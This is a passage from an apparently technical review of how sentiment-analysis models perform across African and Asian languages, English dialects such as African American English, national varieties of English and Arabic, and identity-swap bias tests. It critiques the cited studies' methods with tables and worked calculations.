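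Oromo and Tigrinya had too few tweets for training, so Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned AfroXLMR-large on each of the other languages in turn and tested it on these two. Hausa was the best source for both, with scores of 47.1 for Oromo and 68.6 for Tigrinya. Twi was the worst, with 9.8 and 15.6. Training on all 12 languages together gave slightly lower scores than training on Hausa alone. Annotator agreement on the Oromo labels was low, with a kappa of 0.20, so even an excellent model would often disagree with them. The lower Oromo scores therefore don't necessarily mean that the encoder handles Oromo much worse than Tigrinya.

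### Language models on African tweets and film reviews

In *AfroBench*, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) compared LLMs with fine-tuned encoders on African languages. They have since extended the evaluation to newer models. Their sentiment score combines the AfriSenti tweets with NollySenti, which contains film reviews in four African languages. They wrote five English prompts for each task and report each model's best result.

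| Model | F1 with the best prompt | Average F1 over five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR, fine-tuned | 72.1 | does not apply |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.3 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Aya-101 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| LLaMa 3.1 70B | 52.2 | 43.4 |
| LLaMa 2 7B | 42.3 | 37.5 |

The fine-tuned encoder beat the two best LLMs by about 4 points. Its real lead was probably larger, because Ojo and colleagues chose the best prompt after seeing the results. A firm has to choose its prompt in advance, so the average across prompts is a fairer guide, and by that measure the encoder led by about 7 points. LLaMa 3.1 70B is especially sensitive to the prompt, and its average score was nearly 9 points below its best. Giving the models five labelled examples hardly helped. The sentiment score rose by 1.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.1 for Gemma 2 27B, and fell by 0.3 for GPT-4o.

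A 2025 study cited by Lia and Roy Dipta found similar levels, with GPT-4 reaching an F1 of about 84 on English sentiment but only about 67 in low-resource languages.

All of these LLMs are now out of date. Their scores may also be too high, because AfriSenti is public and Ojo and colleagues could not find out whether the LLMs had been trained on any of the test texts.

### Setswana and Nepali in 2026

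Newer models have been tested on individual languages. The Setswana study by Abdulmumin and colleagues and the Nepali study by Baral and colleagues are natural to compare because both use tweets and three labels and report macro-F1.

| | Setswana | Nepali |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tweets found by keyword and location | Sentences from tweets of nine politicians and two journalists |
| Labelled texts | 3,454 | 3,189 |
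| Positive, neutral, negative | 15%, 43%, 42% | 48%, 33%, 19% |
| If annotators disagreed on polarity | Majority label of three | Sentence discarded |
| Texts in the test set | about 345 | 479 |
| Best LLM | GPT-5, few-shot: 62.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, zero-shot: 89.6 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3, few-shot: 57.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, zero-shot: 89.1 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | AfroXLMR-base: 53.6 | NepBERTa: 87.7 |
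| mBERT, fine-tuned | 50.6 | 77.1 |

The best LLM in Setswana scored 27 points lower than the best LLM in Nepali. mBERT, an older multilingual encoder and the only model in both studies, scored 26 points lower in Setswana. The gap must therefore come mainly from the languages, the test texts or both, rather than from Claude Opus 5.5 being newer than GPT-5.

How Baral and colleagues built the Nepali test set accounts for a large part of the difference in accuracy. Two annotators independently labelled 5,614 sentences. On the 4,943 that both felt able to label, they chose the same polarity 65.5% of the time (kappa 0.465). Baral and colleagues then dropped the sentences on which the two disagreed, and in nearly all of these one annotator had chosen neutral and the other positive or negative. The Setswana team kept tweets with this kind of disagreement whenever two of their three annotators agreed.

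Claude labelled 89.1% of the Nepali test sentences correctly. Suppose it would do equally well on all the sentences that the annotators agreed on, and would match a given annotator on half of the others. Its accuracy against that annotator would then be 0.655 × 89.1% + 0.345 × 50%, or about 76%. By this rough calculation, dropping the disputed sentences could explain about half of the difference between Claude's accuracy in Nepali (89.1%) and GPT-5's in Setswana (62.5%). The 50% is a guess, but even at 70%, dropping those sentences would explain about a quarter of the difference.

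The Setswana annotators seem to have agreed more often than the Nepali annotators did before the filtering. The Setswana kappa was 0.76, though it was calculated with a somewhat different formula and fell as the work went on.

The mix of labels also affects the scores. Only about 52 of the Setswana test tweets are positive, but they determine a third of the macro-F1, so getting five more of them right would raise a model's score by about two points. This also makes the ranking of the models less certain than it looks. GPT-5 with a few examples scored 5 points higher than Gemini, but each was tested in a single run with fixed prompts. On 345 tweets, the margin of error for a difference between two accuracies is about 7 points, though comparing the two models tweet by tweet would make it somewhat smaller.

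The comparison between LLMs and encoders is more informative, because each study tested all its models on the same texts. In Setswana, GPT-5 and Gemini, given no examples, beat every fine-tuned encoder by at least 3 points. This reverses the older AfroBench result. However, Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned only the smaller version of AfroXLMR, and on AfriSenti the large version did 3.3 points better on average. A larger encoder might therefore have matched the LLMs when they were given no examples, but probably not GPT-5 with examples, which was 8.6 points ahead.

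In Nepali, the commercial LLMs and the best encoders scored about the same, but the open-weight LLMs' scores depended on size. Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.7, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is far cheaper to run, scored 79.0, behind the ordinary XLM-R at 84.0. Very few of the better models' errors reversed the polarity. Only 0.4% of Claude's labels had the opposite polarity to the annotators' label, compared with 4.7% for mBERT on the five-point version of the task. Nearly all of Claude's mistakes were between neutral and another label, a distinction on which the Nepali annotators also disagreed.

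Results were very different on another set of Setswana tweets. Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025), in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*, tested five LLMs on 16,787 South African tweets about topics such as policing, health and agriculture. GPT-4 had an F1 of 95.3 in Setswana, 95.3 in the related language Sepedi and 94.1 in English. GPT-4, a 2023 model, therefore scored 33 points higher on these Setswana tweets than GPT-5 did on the others.

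I would not put much weight on 95.3, though, and the paper's own figures give a reason for doubt.

The five LLMs mislabelled between 8% and 13% of the tweets each, but a majority vote among them was wrong on only 0.5%. Even if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong on about 1% of tweets, and LLMs' errors usually aren't independent. The three LLMs in the French and Japanese study, for example, gave the same label about 98% of the time. People may have produced the reference labels by checking the models' output, which would favour the models and could explain the vote's low error rate. Mabokela and colleagues call the reference labels "human-evaluated" but say little about how they made them.

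### The same texts in several languages

Testing every language on the same texts removes differences in topic and in the mix of labels. The clearest results of this kind come from a related task, sorting sentences by topic. The SIB-200 test does this with sentences from FLORES-200, which have been translated into about 200 languages. The table shows accuracy on SIB-200 in English and on average over 14 African languages. Ojo and colleagues measured these scores, and *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces most of them.

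| Model | English | 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 86.3 | 42.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 89.3 | 66.6 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.3 | 74.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.8 | 84.9 | 1.9 |

English scores barely changed between these models, while the average for African languages doubled. The third generation of Google's open Gemma models still had a 13-point gap between the two, but the gap for the two commercial models was small. All five models are older than those in the Setswana and Nepali studies.

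The average depends heavily on which languages it includes. GPT-4o averaged 83.0 on these 14 languages. In a wider comparison that Azime and colleagues also report, it averaged 74.9 on the same kind of topic test for African languages and 88.2 for languages of western, northern and southern Europe. Different prompts may explain some of the gap between 83.0 and 74.9, but the 14 languages also include several of Africa's best-resourced languages, such as Swahili, Hausa and Amharic.

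Topic is also easier to identify than sentiment. A model that recognises only the words for "goal" and "referee" can identify that a sentence is about sport, but not whether the writer is pleased with the result. The gap for sentiment is therefore probably larger than the gap in the table.

The Bengali and English study by Lia and Roy Dipta is the most detailed on sentiment itself. They took 7,350 Bengali sentences with English translations from BanglaBlend, a collection that marks each sentence as formal (Sadhu) or modern (Cholito), and ran four encoders on the Bengali and English versions of each. XLM-T is the tweet-trained encoder described earlier, and IndicBERT specialises in Indian languages. mDistilBERT and Tabularis are compressed models, the latter fine-tuned on synthetic text in many languages.

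The table gives the share of inverted pairs and the average difference between the Bengali and English scores, which can range from 0 to 2.

| Encoder | Inverted pairs | Average difference, all pairs | Cholito | Sadhu | Increase for Sadhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-T | 3.6% | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.286 | 7.6% |
| Tabularis | 8.6% | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.239 | 48.4% |
| IndicBERT | 20.0% | 0.375 | 0.292 | 0.459 | 57.1% |
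| mDistilBERT | 28.7% | 0.417 | 0.379 | 0.456 | 20.5% |

mDistilBERT gave opposite polarities to more than one pair in four. It scored "This is a complete disaster and I hate it" at −0.98 in English and +0.53 in Bengali. IndicBERT is more erratic. Its two scores were within 0.1 of each other for 58% of the pairs, the highest share of the four, but it inverted a fifth of them.

All four encoders were less consistent on Sadhu than on Cholito, and IndicBERT's inconsistency increased the most. Lia and Roy Dipta attribute this to the shortage of formal Bengali in web text, which is reasonable, although they did not examine the training data. Any difference in content between the Sadhu and Cholito sentences could also explain some of the increase. XLM-T's small increase suggests that an encoder need not have this weakness.

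The direction of the difference varies by encoder. IndicBERT scored the English versions higher by 0.106 on average, while mDistilBERT scored the Bengali versions higher by 0.066. These encoders do not share a general tendency to score Bengali as negative.

Lia and Roy Dipta had no human sentiment labels, yet they tend to treat the English score as correct. This is risky, as their own example shows. IndicBERT scored "In football this is called the killer ball or the final ball" at +0.67 in English and −0.81 in Bengali. They attribute the Bengali score to a failure to understand "killer" in context. But the sentence only explains a term, and most people would call it neutral, so the English score is wrong too.

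The inversion rate also favours encoders that often answer "neutral", because Lia and Roy Dipta score a neutral label as 0, and a pair containing a 0 can never be inverted. For example, two encoders might each contradict themselves on 20% of the pairs in which neither label is neutral. If one of them never answers "neutral", its inversion rate is 20%. If the other answers "neutral" for a random half of the texts in each language, only a quarter of its pairs have two non-neutral labels, so its inversion rate is 5%.

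This may partly explain XLM-T's low rate. Since two scores can differ by at most 2, its inverted pairs can account for no more than 0.07 of its average difference of 0.276. The other three quarters must come from pairs that were neutral in one language but not in the other, or that differed only in strength. By average difference, Tabularis is more consistent than XLM-T, even though it inverts more than twice as many pairs.

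Lia and Roy Dipta suggest that compression causes inversions, but the results for the two compressed models give little support for this. One inverted 28.7% of pairs and the other 8.6%, while IndicBERT inverted 20%. The four encoders differ in size, training text and labels, so no single cause stands out.

A dataset with human labels avoids some of these problems. *NusaX* (2022) covers ten local languages of Indonesia: Acehnese, Balinese, Banjarese, Buginese, Javanese, Madurese, Minangkabau, Ngaju, Sundanese and Toba Batak. Bilingual speakers translated sentiment-labeled Indonesian comments and reviews into each language, with further human checks. The dataset also has Indonesian and English versions.

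Each translation keeps the label of its Indonesian original, so a researcher can compare accuracy across all 12 languages on the same content and the same mix of labels. If a model gets 85% in Indonesian and 65% in Buginese, the gap must come from how the model handles Buginese or from the translation, rather than from harder topics.

### What translation does to sentiment

Lia and Roy Dipta cite earlier work that found translation can distort how strongly positive or negative a text sounds. That work also found that systems that translate text before analyzing its sentiment can have high overall accuracy but still miss culturally specific ways of expressing emotion.

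AfriSenti gives examples of how translation can change a text's sentiment. Young Twi speakers say "gyae gyimii", literally "stop fooling", to mean "stop", and the literal translation sounds more hostile. "Tweaa" was once an insult in Twi but has become a playful expression. If a translation kept the insult, an English reader would interpret it as negative, and a model trained on English would classify it as negative too.

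Translation can also make a text easier to classify. Muhammad and colleagues give two Igbo sentences that differ only by a question mark. With the question mark, the sentence insults someone by asking whether they will ever talk sensibly, and without it, the sentence praises them for sometimes acting with great maturity. Twitter users often leave out punctuation, so the Igbo text alone may not show which meaning the writer intended. A translator into English has to choose one, so the English version is clear. In a matched test, the model would seem to do worse in Igbo than in English, but a human reader would find the Igbo harder too.

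Translated test sets also tend to be tidier than real messages. One Hausa tweet in AfriSenti reads "Aunt rahma i luv u wallah irin totally dinnan", which mixes Hausa, English and Arabic with informal spelling. A careful translator working from Indonesian or English would be unlikely to write this in Hausa. If models are less accurate on such mixtures, they will score higher on translated texts than on real messages. Translations may also stay close to the vocabulary and sentence structure of the original, which would help a model trained on far more text in the original language.

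Researchers could measure part of the effect by asking native speakers to label the translations without seeing the original labels. They would have to compare the share of labels that changed with how often two people normally disagree about the same text. In the Nepali study, which involved no translation, two annotators disagreed about polarity on 34.5% of the sentences.

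## Accuracy compared across dialects and national varieties

A single score for a whole language can hide differences among its speakers. In Bengali, for example, the encoders that Lia and Roy Dipta tested were less consistent on formal sentences than on modern ones. The same problem exists in English, and several research teams have looked for it in African American English (AAE).

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English with over 30 million speakers. Speakers use "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday") and "done" for completed ones ("she done left already"). They can leave out "is" and "are" ("She a nurse") and use several negative words to express one negation ("He ain't got no car"). Not all African Americans use AAE, and some people of other backgrounds do.

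### Early tests on African American English

One way to test a model for dialect bias is to give it the same message in two dialects. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an early collection of such pairs. In 2020, Groenwold and colleagues matched 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by crowd workers, and compared the text a language model generated from each. Later work on sentiment uses the same design.

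*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compares how VADER, TextBlob and Flair score sentences with and without African American English (AAE) expressions. The sentences came from tweets, automatic captions of YouTube film reviews and transcribed interviews. Flair, a classifier that learns from labelled examples, scored sentences with AAE expressions as more negative in the film reviews and interviews. VADER and TextBlob scores shifted only mildly.

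Resende and colleagues count this in favour of word lists, but one of their examples suggests caution. Flair scored "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" at +0.98 and an AAE version, which has the n-word in place of "friends", at −0.73. TextBlob scored both at 0, but it also gives 0 to a sentence in which it recognises nothing, so equal scores can mean that a tool failed to analyse either dialect.

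The study also measures AAE loosely, by counting expressions from a dictionary of African American speech with more than 1,800 entries. By this count, white interviewees from Ohio used 0.97 AAE expressions per sentence and African American interviewees used 0.96, so the dictionary must contain many everyday English words. None of the sentences had human sentiment labels, so the scores cannot show which tool was more accurate.

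### Anger in Los Angeles tweets

A more detailed study of AAE, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025), examines emotion classification rather than polarity. It started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014, and kept 2.7 million after removing very short tweets and tweets with links.

They gave each tweet a dialect density, which is a number for how strongly it shows features of AAE. The score covers 15 features. To detect some of them, a program searches for particular spellings, such as "aint", "finna" or "talmbout" (talking about). For others, it looks for patterns of word classes, such as "done" followed by a verb. Three features depend on GPT-2, an old language model, which measures how much the probability of a sentence changes when a program rewrites it in General American English, the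 US variety without noticeable regional or ethnic markers. Dorn and colleagues rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and took the average:

density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅) / 15

Tweets counted as dialect-heavy if their density was 0.07 or more. This is a low threshold, since a tweet with one feature at full strength and none of the others has a density of 1/15, or about 0.067. Still, density correlates with neighbourhood demographics, at 0.68 with the share of African American residents and −0.66 with the share of white residents.

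Twelve annotators then labelled a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy, marking each of seven emotions as absent, slight or strong. Three of the twelve were ingroup annotators, meaning members of the community whose language they were labelling, in this case African Americans who speak AAE. For dialect-heavy tweets, Dorn and colleagues used only the ingroup labels. For the other tweets they used everyone's labels, with an average of 3.4 people per tweet.

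Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular encoder-based emotion classifier, wrongly detected it in 25% of the low-density tweets and 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. The other three models that worked reasonably well had similar problems. The table shows how many times higher each error rate was on dialect-heavy tweets than on low-density ones. Latimer is a version of GPT tuned on texts including folk tales and community oral histories.

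| Model | Anger wrongly found | Disgust wrongly found | Joy missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa trained on GoEmotions | 2.3 | 2.5 | not given |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | not given | 1.8 |

The ratios don't show how large the gaps are. GPT-4o-mini has the highest ratio for anger, but its overall false positive rate is only 12%, so its rates on the two groups must be roughly 7% and 20%. SpanEmo's gap is much larger, at 35 points, partly because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo's score for it reached 0.05. At this low threshold, SpanEmo found 91% of the angry tweets, but only 49% of its anger labels were right. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false positives in both groups and could change the gap considerably.

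Chance is unlikely to explain SpanEmo's gap. Even if only half the tweets in each group were free of anger, the margin of error would be about 9 points. Having different annotators for the two groups probably does not explain it either. The ingroup annotators marked more anger than the others, which should have reduced false positives on dialect-heavy tweets. They also agreed well about anger, with a kappa of 0.71. But there were only three of them, and 24% of the dialect-heavy tweets were labeled by just one person.

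Swearing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two of the 15 features are the n-word and compounds ending in "-ass", as in "some random-ass bar", so a tweet can score as dialect-heavy partly because it contains profanity. In regressions by Dorn and colleagues, the models' labels were most closely related to the "-ass" compounds and then to the n-word, while the ingroup annotators' labels were most closely related to "done" for completed actions. This fits the idea that models label profanity as anger where AAE speakers often don't. But tweets full of swearing in General American English might then produce many of the same errors, and the study did not match the two groups on profanity. Resende and colleagues found that leaving out sentences with swear words made no significant difference to their results, but they tested other tools, mostly on other kinds of text.

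In the regressions for anger, the dialect features account for only 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's labels and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's. The rest must come from the content of the tweets and from features that the density score does not cover.

Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and compared the predictions with census data. The models tended to predict more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (r = 0.27) and less in those with more white residents (r = −0.51). A map of a city's mood based on these models would therefore show Black neighbourhoods as angrier.

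That is a real risk, but the correlation is weaker evidence of error than the labelled sample. Nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets, so some of the pattern could reflect real differences in what people tweeted about. With an r of 0.27, the share of African American residents accounts for only about 7% of the variation between neighbourhoods. That r is also the median over several models, two of which (small versions of Llama and DeepSeek) agreed with the human annotators hardly more often than chance.

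The tweets are more than ten years old, and their slang is dated. Anger and disgust are negative and joy is positive, so a polarity model with the same weaknesses would label African American English (AAE) as negative too often. The study did not test this directly.

### The same tweet in two dialects

For *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 tweets from African American English into standard American English, then asked four LLMs to label both versions positive, neutral or negative. The two labels differed for 21 to 28% of the tweets, depending on the model.

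The study concludes that the models are biased against African American English (AAE), and the results for Llama 3.1 8B give some support for this. When tweets were translated from AAE into standard English, the model's label changed from negative to neutral for 298 of them and from neutral to negative for only 94. But the translations do not always keep the tone. "Not goin to sleep til she wake dat ass up" became "I am not going to sleep until she wakes up", which is milder, so a model that labels the translation more favourably may be right about both versions.

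There were also no human labels, so when two labels differ, it is unclear which is wrong. In one tweet, the writer thanks God for the morning and then asks for strength because people are "irking my nerves". Claude 3 Haiku labelled it negative in AAE and positive in translation, and a human annotator could defend either label.

The share of matching labels, like the inversion rate for translations, does not show which version received the more positive label. Hassan and colleagues call Claude 3 Haiku the least biased of the four models because it labelled the most AAE tweets positive, although it has the lowest agreement between dialects (72%). Labelling more AAE tweets positive does not show less bias, because a model can do so and still favour the standard English versions.

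*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* repeats the test on 17,479 tweets with six open-weight LLMs and a newer translator, Gemini 3 Flash. It also uses the translator to turn each standard version back into AAE, so each tweet has two AAE versions and one standard version. Three native AAE speakers checked a sample of 2,000. The best model labeled the original tweet and its standard version differently for 15% of tweets, and the worst did so for 53%.

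To separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, the study includes only tweets where a model gives both AAE versions the same label and the native speakers found the back-translation natural. Of these, 13 to 48% still get a different label in standard English. The study concludes that translation explains only a small part of the disagreement.

Another possibility is that some of the models are simply erratic. The published figures allow a rough check, because

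share where all three labels match = share where the two AAE labels match × share of those where the standard label matches too

The second share is the first divided by the third. It is an estimate because the study calculated the third share on a smaller set of tweets.

| Model | Same label for AAE tweet and standard version | Same label for two AAE versions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 97% |
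| Phi-4 14B | 81% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 80% | 92% |
| Phi-3 Medium 14B | 78% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 49% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 53% |

The last two models, which look the most biased, change their label almost as often between two AAE versions of a tweet as between AAE and standard English. Most of their label changes therefore reflect instability rather than dialect. This instability may come from how the study ran the models, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 79% in the test by Hassan and colleagues.

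The results for the first four models are better evidence of a dialect effect. These models rarely change their label between two AAE versions of a tweet, but they change it for 15 to 22% of tweets when the dialect changes. Phi-3 Medium got 78% in both studies, even though the translators were different. For these models, the wording of the dialect itself seems to affect the label. The study does not report whether the labels become more negative in AAE or which label is correct.

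### Australian, Indian and British English

The largest reported gap in accuracy is between national varieties of English, although they differ less in grammar, at least in writing, than AAE and standard American English do. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Google reviews of places in Australia, India and the United Kingdom, and comments from Reddit forums about each country. They kept only two- and four-star reviews because one- and five-star reviews were too easy to classify. An annotator for each variety then labelled the texts positive or negative and discarded those that were not clearly either.

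For each variety, the F-scores below are macro-F1 averaged over nine models (six encoders and three LLMs) fine-tuned and tested on that variety.

| | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score, Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| F-score, Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Google reviews for training | 946 | 1,648 | 1,817 |
| Average words, Google reviews | 64 | 44 | 72 |
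| Average words, Reddit comments | 52 | 27 | 38 |
| Positive share, Google reviews | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| Positive share, Reddit comments | 32% | 25% | 12% |
| Kappa with a second annotator | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Indian English has the lowest scores on both kinds of text. A lack of training data can't be the reason, because Australian English had the fewest reviews and the best score. The mix of labels was nearly the same in all three countries, so it can't explain the gap on Google reviews either.

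One of the nine models, Qwen2.5-72B, clearly failed on the Google reviews. It averaged 0.45 across the three varieties, while a program that always answers "positive" would get about 0.43. But its failure accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even if Qwen had scored zero on Indian reviews, the other eight models would have averaged only 0.72 on them, compared with at least 0.93 on Australian ones.

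The gap depends on the model. Mistral, the best of the nine, averaged 0.91 over the three varieties, so it must have scored at least 0.73 on Indian reviews, even if it scored a perfect 1 on the other two. A firm that picked a strong model would probably see a smaller gap than the one in the table.

Many Indians mix English with Hindi or another language within a text, but this code-mixing seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. It does affect the Reddit comments, where a language identifier gave the Indian texts lower probabilities of being English. However, Srirag and colleagues removed any Google review with a probability below 98%, and the gap is much larger on the Google reviews. They also examined 90 Indian texts that Mistral had misclassified and found code-mixing only 8 times.

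The 90 misclassified Indian texts contained 97 dialect features, compared with 9 in 70 misclassified Australian texts. Most were missing articles, as in "Kamal is playing cameo role", or missing pronouns. Like the French and Japanese error analysis by Rajiv and colleagues, these counts cover only the errors, so they cannot show that missing articles caused the errors. The 90 Indian texts also include errors from a separate sarcasm detection task.

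The cross-variety tests give another reason to doubt that dialect is the main cause. Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on one variety and tested it on the other two, and its sentiment scores stayed fairly stable whichever variety it trained on. If Indian English expressed polarity in ways that Australian English does not, training on Australian texts should have made Mistral clearly worse at Indian ones. For sarcasm, training on one variety did lower the scores on the others.

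Label quality may matter more than how hard each variety is to understand. In a preliminary trial, Srirag and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, on Google reviews with the star ratings as labels, counting two stars as negative and four as positive. It scored 0.79 in Australian English, 0.76 in Indian and 0.81 in British. Indian English therefore trailed the other two by 3 to 5 points, compared with 22 to 30 in the main experiment, where one annotator per variety supplied the labels. The models also differed, so labels may not explain the whole change. But if the Indian reviews were much harder to understand, DistilBERT should have struggled with them too.

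The second annotator relabelled only 50 texts per variety. Agreement was about as good on the Indian labels as on the Australian ones, which suggests that the Indian annotator was not careless, but 50 texts are too few to be sure. Two annotators can also agree and still separate positive from negative texts in a way that is hard for the models to learn.

Differences in topic could explain part of the smaller gap on Reddit. The Indian comments came from forums on national politics and Bollywood gossip, among others, and some of the British ones came from a meme forum. The comments also differ in length, and a 27-word comment gives a model less information than a 52-word one. But length does not seem decisive, because the models did better on Indian Reddit comments than on the longer Indian Google reviews.

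### Arabic and Bengali dialects

Outside English, the broadest collection is the one by Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*. It covers 281 language varieties, but sentiment only for nine varieties of Arabic. They measured how much worse a model does in a variety with a relative gap:

gap = (score in the standard variety − score in the other variety) / score in the standard variety

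A ten-point drop is therefore a larger relative gap when the standard score is 50 than when it is 90. If Australian English were used as the standard variety, the gap for Indian English in the previous table would be 32% on Google reviews and 12% on Reddit comments.

For Arabic sentiment, the best F1 scores that Faisal and colleagues obtained averaged 80.3 out of 100 across nine varieties, with 94.6 for Tunisian Arabic and 58.9 for South Levantine Arabic. This 36-point gap is weak evidence about the dialects themselves, because the texts come from eight datasets built by eight teams, so topic, labelling rules and difficulty vary along with dialect. The models, which include mBERT, XLM-R and Mistral 7B, are also old. The scores are useful mainly as a warning that a model's accuracy in "Arabic" may not apply to the Arabic that a firm's customers write.

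A better way to tell whether a gap comes from the test sets is to estimate how large it would be if only their make-up differed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) does this for a related task, detecting sexism in Egyptian, Saudi and Moroccan comments. Most models scored lowest on the Egyptian comments. Even among comments with the same level of annotator agreement, models misclassified the Egyptian ones more often. The make-up of the test set explained only a small part of the gap, and how dialectal the comments were, on a scale from Modern Standard Arabic to full dialect, did not explain most of it either. The remaining possible causes are the content of the comments, the models' knowledge of Egyptian Arabic and the way the Egyptian annotators judged sexism. No comparable analysis exists for the sentiment gaps in *BESSTIE* or *DIALECTBENCH*, although it would need only the individual annotators'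 labels.

*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) isolates the effect of grammar by giving models two versions of exam questions that differ in a single grammatical feature. One version uses a form typical of a prestigious Arabic dialect, and the other uses a form typical of a less prestigious one. Nearly all the models answered the prestigious version more accurately, but usually by a small margin. The study cites similar work on English, where accuracy was 0.5 to 5% lower for non-prestigious varieties. If the same is true of sentiment analysis, a missing article or an unusual verb form can't explain a gap of 20 or 30 points.

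In *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open-weight LLMs the same questions in standard Bengali and in regional dialects. Native speakers of each dialect corrected the translations. Another LLM, with human checks, rated each dialect answer out of ten against the same model's answer to the standard Bengali question. Answers averaged 7.68 for questions in the Tangail dialect and 5.44 for questions in the Chittagong dialect, which is much further from standard Bengali. Larger models were not consistently better.

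Since the questions were the same, topic cannot explain this difference. Vocabulary and spelling are more likely causes, because Bengali dialects have no standard spelling and a model may never have seen a word as a Chittagong speaker would write it. The effect on sentiment analysis could be smaller, since a few recognisable words are often enough to show whether a writer is pleased, or larger, if the words that express the feeling are local ones. *ANUBHUTI* (2025), which introduces a sentiment dataset for regional Bengali, describes earlier datasets and models of this kind as "virtually nonexistent", so researchers have had little to test this with.

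## Experiments that change only the identity in a sentence

Comparing dialects requires changing a text's wording, which can also change its tone. An identity-swap test changes only the person or group that a sentence mentions, so it measures how a model treats the people a text is about, regardless of who wrote it.

Take the template "The conversation with [person] was irritating". A researcher fills the gap with "him" and then with "her", scores both sentences and subtracts one score from the other. The Spanish template gives "La conversación con él fue irritante" and "La conversación con ella fue irritante". The conversation is equally irritating in both versions, so the gap should be zero. Any one gap could be a quirk of one sentence, so the researcher repeats the swap over many templates and takes the average:

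average gap = sum of (score with group A − score with group B) / number of pairs

Since the test needs no sentiment labels, it suits languages that have few. Das and colleagues used the same design to audit Bengali tools.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) introduced this design to sentiment analysis. Its Equity Evaluation Corpus consists of 8,640 short English sentences built from eleven templates. Seven templates contain an emotion word ("[Person] feels angry") and four are neutral ("I saw [person] in the market"). The [person] slot is filled with one of 20 first names associated with African Americans, one of 20 associated with European Americans, or a phrase from a male and female pair such as "my son" and "my daughter".

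Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave the sentences to entrants in a 2018 competition on tweets. The entrants knew only that the sentences were a second test set of unknown origin. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of predictions, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Of these, 36 predicted how positive the writer's state of mind was, the task closest to polarity.

| Result for the 36 submissions | Women compared with men | African American compared with European American names |
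|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher scores | 22 | 4 |
| Significantly lower scores | 9 | 29 |
| No significant difference | 5 | 3 |

Most submissions scored sentences about women as more positive and sentences with African American names as less positive. The gaps were small. For the 29 submissions in the last column, the average gap was 0.011 over the pairs in which the African American names scored lower. Across all tasks, submissions with a significant difference had average gaps of at most 0.03, although one swap changed a score by 0.34.

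Shifts of this size rarely change a label. Suppose a firm labels a text positive when its score is above 0.5, and its scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lowering every score by 0.011 would change about 1% of the labels, and lowering every score by 0.03 about 3%. Most of the harm would come from errors that all point the same way and so add up in totals.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad found bias in more submissions for race than for gender, but their gender comparisons were noisier. For race, they compared the average over 20 names with the average over 20 others, which reduces the effect of any single name. For gender, ten of every eleven comparisons were between two individual phrases.

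A system with no significant gender difference can still be sensitive to gender. On the anger task, the 12 submissions with no significant difference had typical gaps of about 0.04 in each direction, more than twice those of the other submissions. Their scores changed substantially when the gender was swapped, but in no consistent direction, and most of these submissions also did badly on real tweets.

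### Translating the templates

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to build German, Japanese, Spanish and Chinese versions of the test. Each has 2,004 to 6,360 pairs for each kind of bias.

Grammar caused the first difficulty. Turning "He feels angry" into "She feels angry" changes one word in English, but in Spanish "enfadado" must also become "enfadada", so a gap in scores could come from the adjective as well as from the person. German also has case endings. Some templates had to change too, because a literal translation would sound odd. Chinese does not use "himself" as English does, so "found himself in a horrible situation" became a sentence about experiencing a horrible thing.

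The groups being compared also have to change with the language. African American first names are a poor way to test for prejudice in Japan, so Goldfarb-Tarrant's team used terms for minorities such as Koreans in the Japanese test. The German test uses groups such as Turks, and the Spanish one uses first names associated with immigrants. The team found no comparable source for Chinese, so that version tests only gender. "Racial bias" therefore means something different in each language, and a larger gap in German than in Japanese would not show that German models are more prejudiced.

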